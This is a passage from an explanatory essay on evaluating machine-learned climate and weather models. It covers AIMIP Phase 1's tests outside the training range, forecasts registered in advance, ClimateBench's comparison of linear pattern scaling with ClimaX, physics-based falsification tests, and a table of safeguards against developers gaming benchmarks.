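A model can also do well because the test resembles the conditions its developers tuned it to. AIMIP, a comparison of machine-learned climate models, tests for this in two ways. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round, which included eight AI models from six groups.

The groups could train the machine-learned parts of their models only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each group then simulated the atmosphere five times from October 1978 to the end of 2024, using the observed sea temperatures and sea ice. The years 2015 to 2024 served as the test. The groups also repeated the simulations with the sea 2 degrees and then 4 degrees warmer everywhere, conditions far outside anything in the training data.

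The organisers banned carbon dioxide concentration as an input because it rose steadily throughout the training period, so a network could use it to tell the date. The network could learn that a major El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, occurred when carbon dioxide reached a certain level. It would then reproduce the event at the right time without having learned anything about its effects.

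On average climate, most of the AI models were closer to ERA5 than CM4, a physics-based model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. That is a weak result in their favour, because they had trained on ERA5 and nobody had tuned CM4 to it. The other tests separated the models more clearly:

| Models | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | captured fairly well | land warms more than the sea, as physics-based models predict |
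| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | captured fairly well | warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | too little | sea air warms too little, and the land cools |

cBottle shows why such tests are worth running. Its map of temperature trends over the training years was about as accurate as CM4's, but the model underestimated the warming of the test years and simulated cooler continents when the sea warmed. ArchesWeather passed the test on later years but missed the extra warming over land, so even passing a test on ten new years doesn't guarantee a sensible response to a larger change.

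The comparison has some flaws. DLESyM was trained on data up to the middle of 2016, which included part of the test period. Some groups also gave their networks a constant in place of sea temperature over land, and left it unchanged when they warmed the sea. This created a contrast that wasn't in the training data, which might explain why some models cooled the land. But ArchesWeather also used a constant and didn't cool the land, and ACE2.1 cooled the land without using one.

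The carbon dioxide ban also had a drawback. An earlier, similar version of ACE2.1 that received carbon dioxide as an input followed the warming trend. ACE2.1 didn't, and Henn and colleagues think the ban is the likely reason. This doesn't show that the earlier version had learned the greenhouse effect, because it could have used carbon dioxide as a proxy for the date. The ban doesn't remove every such proxy, since sea temperatures also rise over the period.

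A model without carbon dioxide as an input can't predict the effects of changing it, which is a large part of what people want from a climate model. Beucler and colleagues therefore want models to include influences such as greenhouse gases as explicit inputs that researchers can change independently, the opposite of the ban. Henn and colleagues hope to relax the ban once they have a suitable training method.

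No observations exist for a sea 4 degrees warmer, so the organisers judged those runs against physics-based models. This comparison is enough to reject a model in which the land cools, but not to choose between two plausible amounts of warming.

### Forecasts made before the event

AIMIP's test years were over before the groups built their models. The organisers asked for documentation of how each group tuned and selected its model, but a rule can't stop someone from looking at known results. Nobody can look at the results if forecasts are submitted before the event. In the European Centre's AI Weather Quest, teams submit forecasts in real time for several weeks ahead.

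Registering forecasts in advance makes it impossible for data from the test period to leak into the model, or for developers to choose favourable test years or redefine a dry spell afterwards. Reporting protocols rely on developers to avoid these problems themselves. Registered forecasts are also much easier to audit than medical trials, because anyone can check whether a forecast was registered before the period it covers.

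Damping still lowers the squared error. A company can also enter many versions and advertise the luckiest, unless the organisers limit entries or wait for a second season.

The main drawback of judging models by their forecasts is the time it takes. Suppose one model's true average lead over another is 1 point per week, but the weekly difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the weeks are independent, the expected lead reaches two standard errors only after 100 weekly forecasts, or almost two years. By then, the developers may have replaced both models. For climate projections decades ahead, the wait is too long to help anyone choose a model now.

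### A simple method that wins

Comparing a model with a good simple baseline takes far fewer resources. ClimateBench, a public benchmark, tests emulators of a full climate model. An emulator receives a path of future emissions and must predict what the full model would simulate for each part of the world in 2080–2100.

Researchers had been citing ClimaX, a neural network with 108 million parameters, as the best emulator on this benchmark. In *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) compared ClimaX with linear pattern scaling, a method from 1990. The method fits one straight line from total carbon dioxide emissions to global temperature, then another from global temperature to the local climate in each grid cell. It has about 27,700 parameters.

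| Error in the regional pattern | Linear pattern scaling | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Difference between daily high and low | 8.02 | 6.69 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy rainfall | 2.25 | 2.68 |

The linear method had the lower error on three of the four variables. But for each variable, ClimateBench also scores the global average and a combination of the two, and across all 12 results, each method did better on six. The network was 3,900 times larger than the linear method but showed no clear overall improvement over it.

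ClimateBench included the linear method but gave it the true global temperatures from the test, which was an unfair advantage. Later studies left the method out when they named the best emulator. Lütjens and colleagues made the comparison fair by having the method predict global temperature from emissions.

The researchers also found that the benchmark favoured simple methods. Its targets are averages of only three climate simulations, so they still contain a lot of chance variation, and a flexible network can fit that variation as if it were a response to emissions. History matching avoids a similar mistake by not rewarding a closer fit than the stated errors justify. The researchers repeated the test with another climate model that had 50 simulations per emission path, which reduces the noise in an average to about a quarter of its level with three. A different neural network then beat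 the linear method on regional rainfall, with an error of 0.0748 against 0.0785, but was still worse on temperature. With the new data, the network needed about six simulations per path to match the linear method on rainfall.

A baseline is easy to run, but someone has to give it the same information as the models it is compared with and check that the test isn't mostly noise. It keeps readers from mistaking a score that is easy to get for progress, but it can't show whether a model beat it through skill or tuning.

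### Forecasts that physics rules out

These comparisons might not reveal an impossible forecast. Ben-Bouallègue proposes looking for such forecasts directly and calls this falsification, a term borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper. For Popper, an observation falsifies a theory if the theory rules it out. Here, researchers accept the theory and test the forecast against it. A forecast can fail this test even if its average error is low.

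One such test checks the balance of forces on the wind. A few kilometres up, the wind blows mostly along lines of equal pressure, at a speed that depends on how sharply the pressure changes with distance. The rest of the wind, called the ageostrophic wind, is usually small but helps air rise and storms develop. Suppose the pressure pattern implies a wind of 10 metres per second and the forecast has 12 in the same direction, so the ageostrophic part is 2. If a network halves that part, it adds only 1 metre per second of error to the wind but may badly misrepresent how the storm grows. In a 2024 study that Ben-Bouallègue cites, Massimo Bonavita checked whether ageostrophic winds in machine-learned forecasts had a realistic strength and location.

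Some tests examine a model's behaviour instead of its ordinary forecasts. For example, researchers can disturb the simulated atmosphere in one place and see whether the effect spreads in a way that physics allows.

Passing a test of this kind is little evidence of accuracy, since a forecast can obey every physical law and still predict the wrong weather. Developers can also satisfy a known test without improving anything else, for instance by setting negative rainfall to zero after the model has run. The tests also take expert time, and researchers have not agreed on whether or how to turn the results into a number. That makes it hard to rank models by physical realism or to say how much realism a given use requires. Ben-Bouallègue accepts that people sometimes want physical realism more than they need it, since forecasts from physics-based models contain artefacts too. But he considers it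 essential for climate projections, where a model has to work in conditions unlike any it was trained on.

### Which safeguard for which kind of gaming?

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights or metrics | concentrating on the best-rewarded score | gambling on one metric | no fair notice, and outsiders can't check the scoring |
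| Same statistical correction | damping, or choosing an output to suit the score | averaging over outcomes, unrealistic maps | the score describes potential, not the forecast as issued |
| Same fine-tuning | rehearsing a benchmark's style of question | memorised answers | many training runs, and access to every model |
| Tests outside the tuned range | fits that hold only in familiar conditions | errors that physics-based models share | no observations for the most demanding tests |
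| Forecasts made in advance | leaks, favourable test years, changed definitions | damping, many entries | months or years of waiting |
| Simple baselines | presenting an easy score as progress | tuning that goes beyond the baseline | care to make the comparison fair |
| Tests against physical law | impossible forecasts with good scores | plausible but wrong forecasts | expert time, and no agreed scale |
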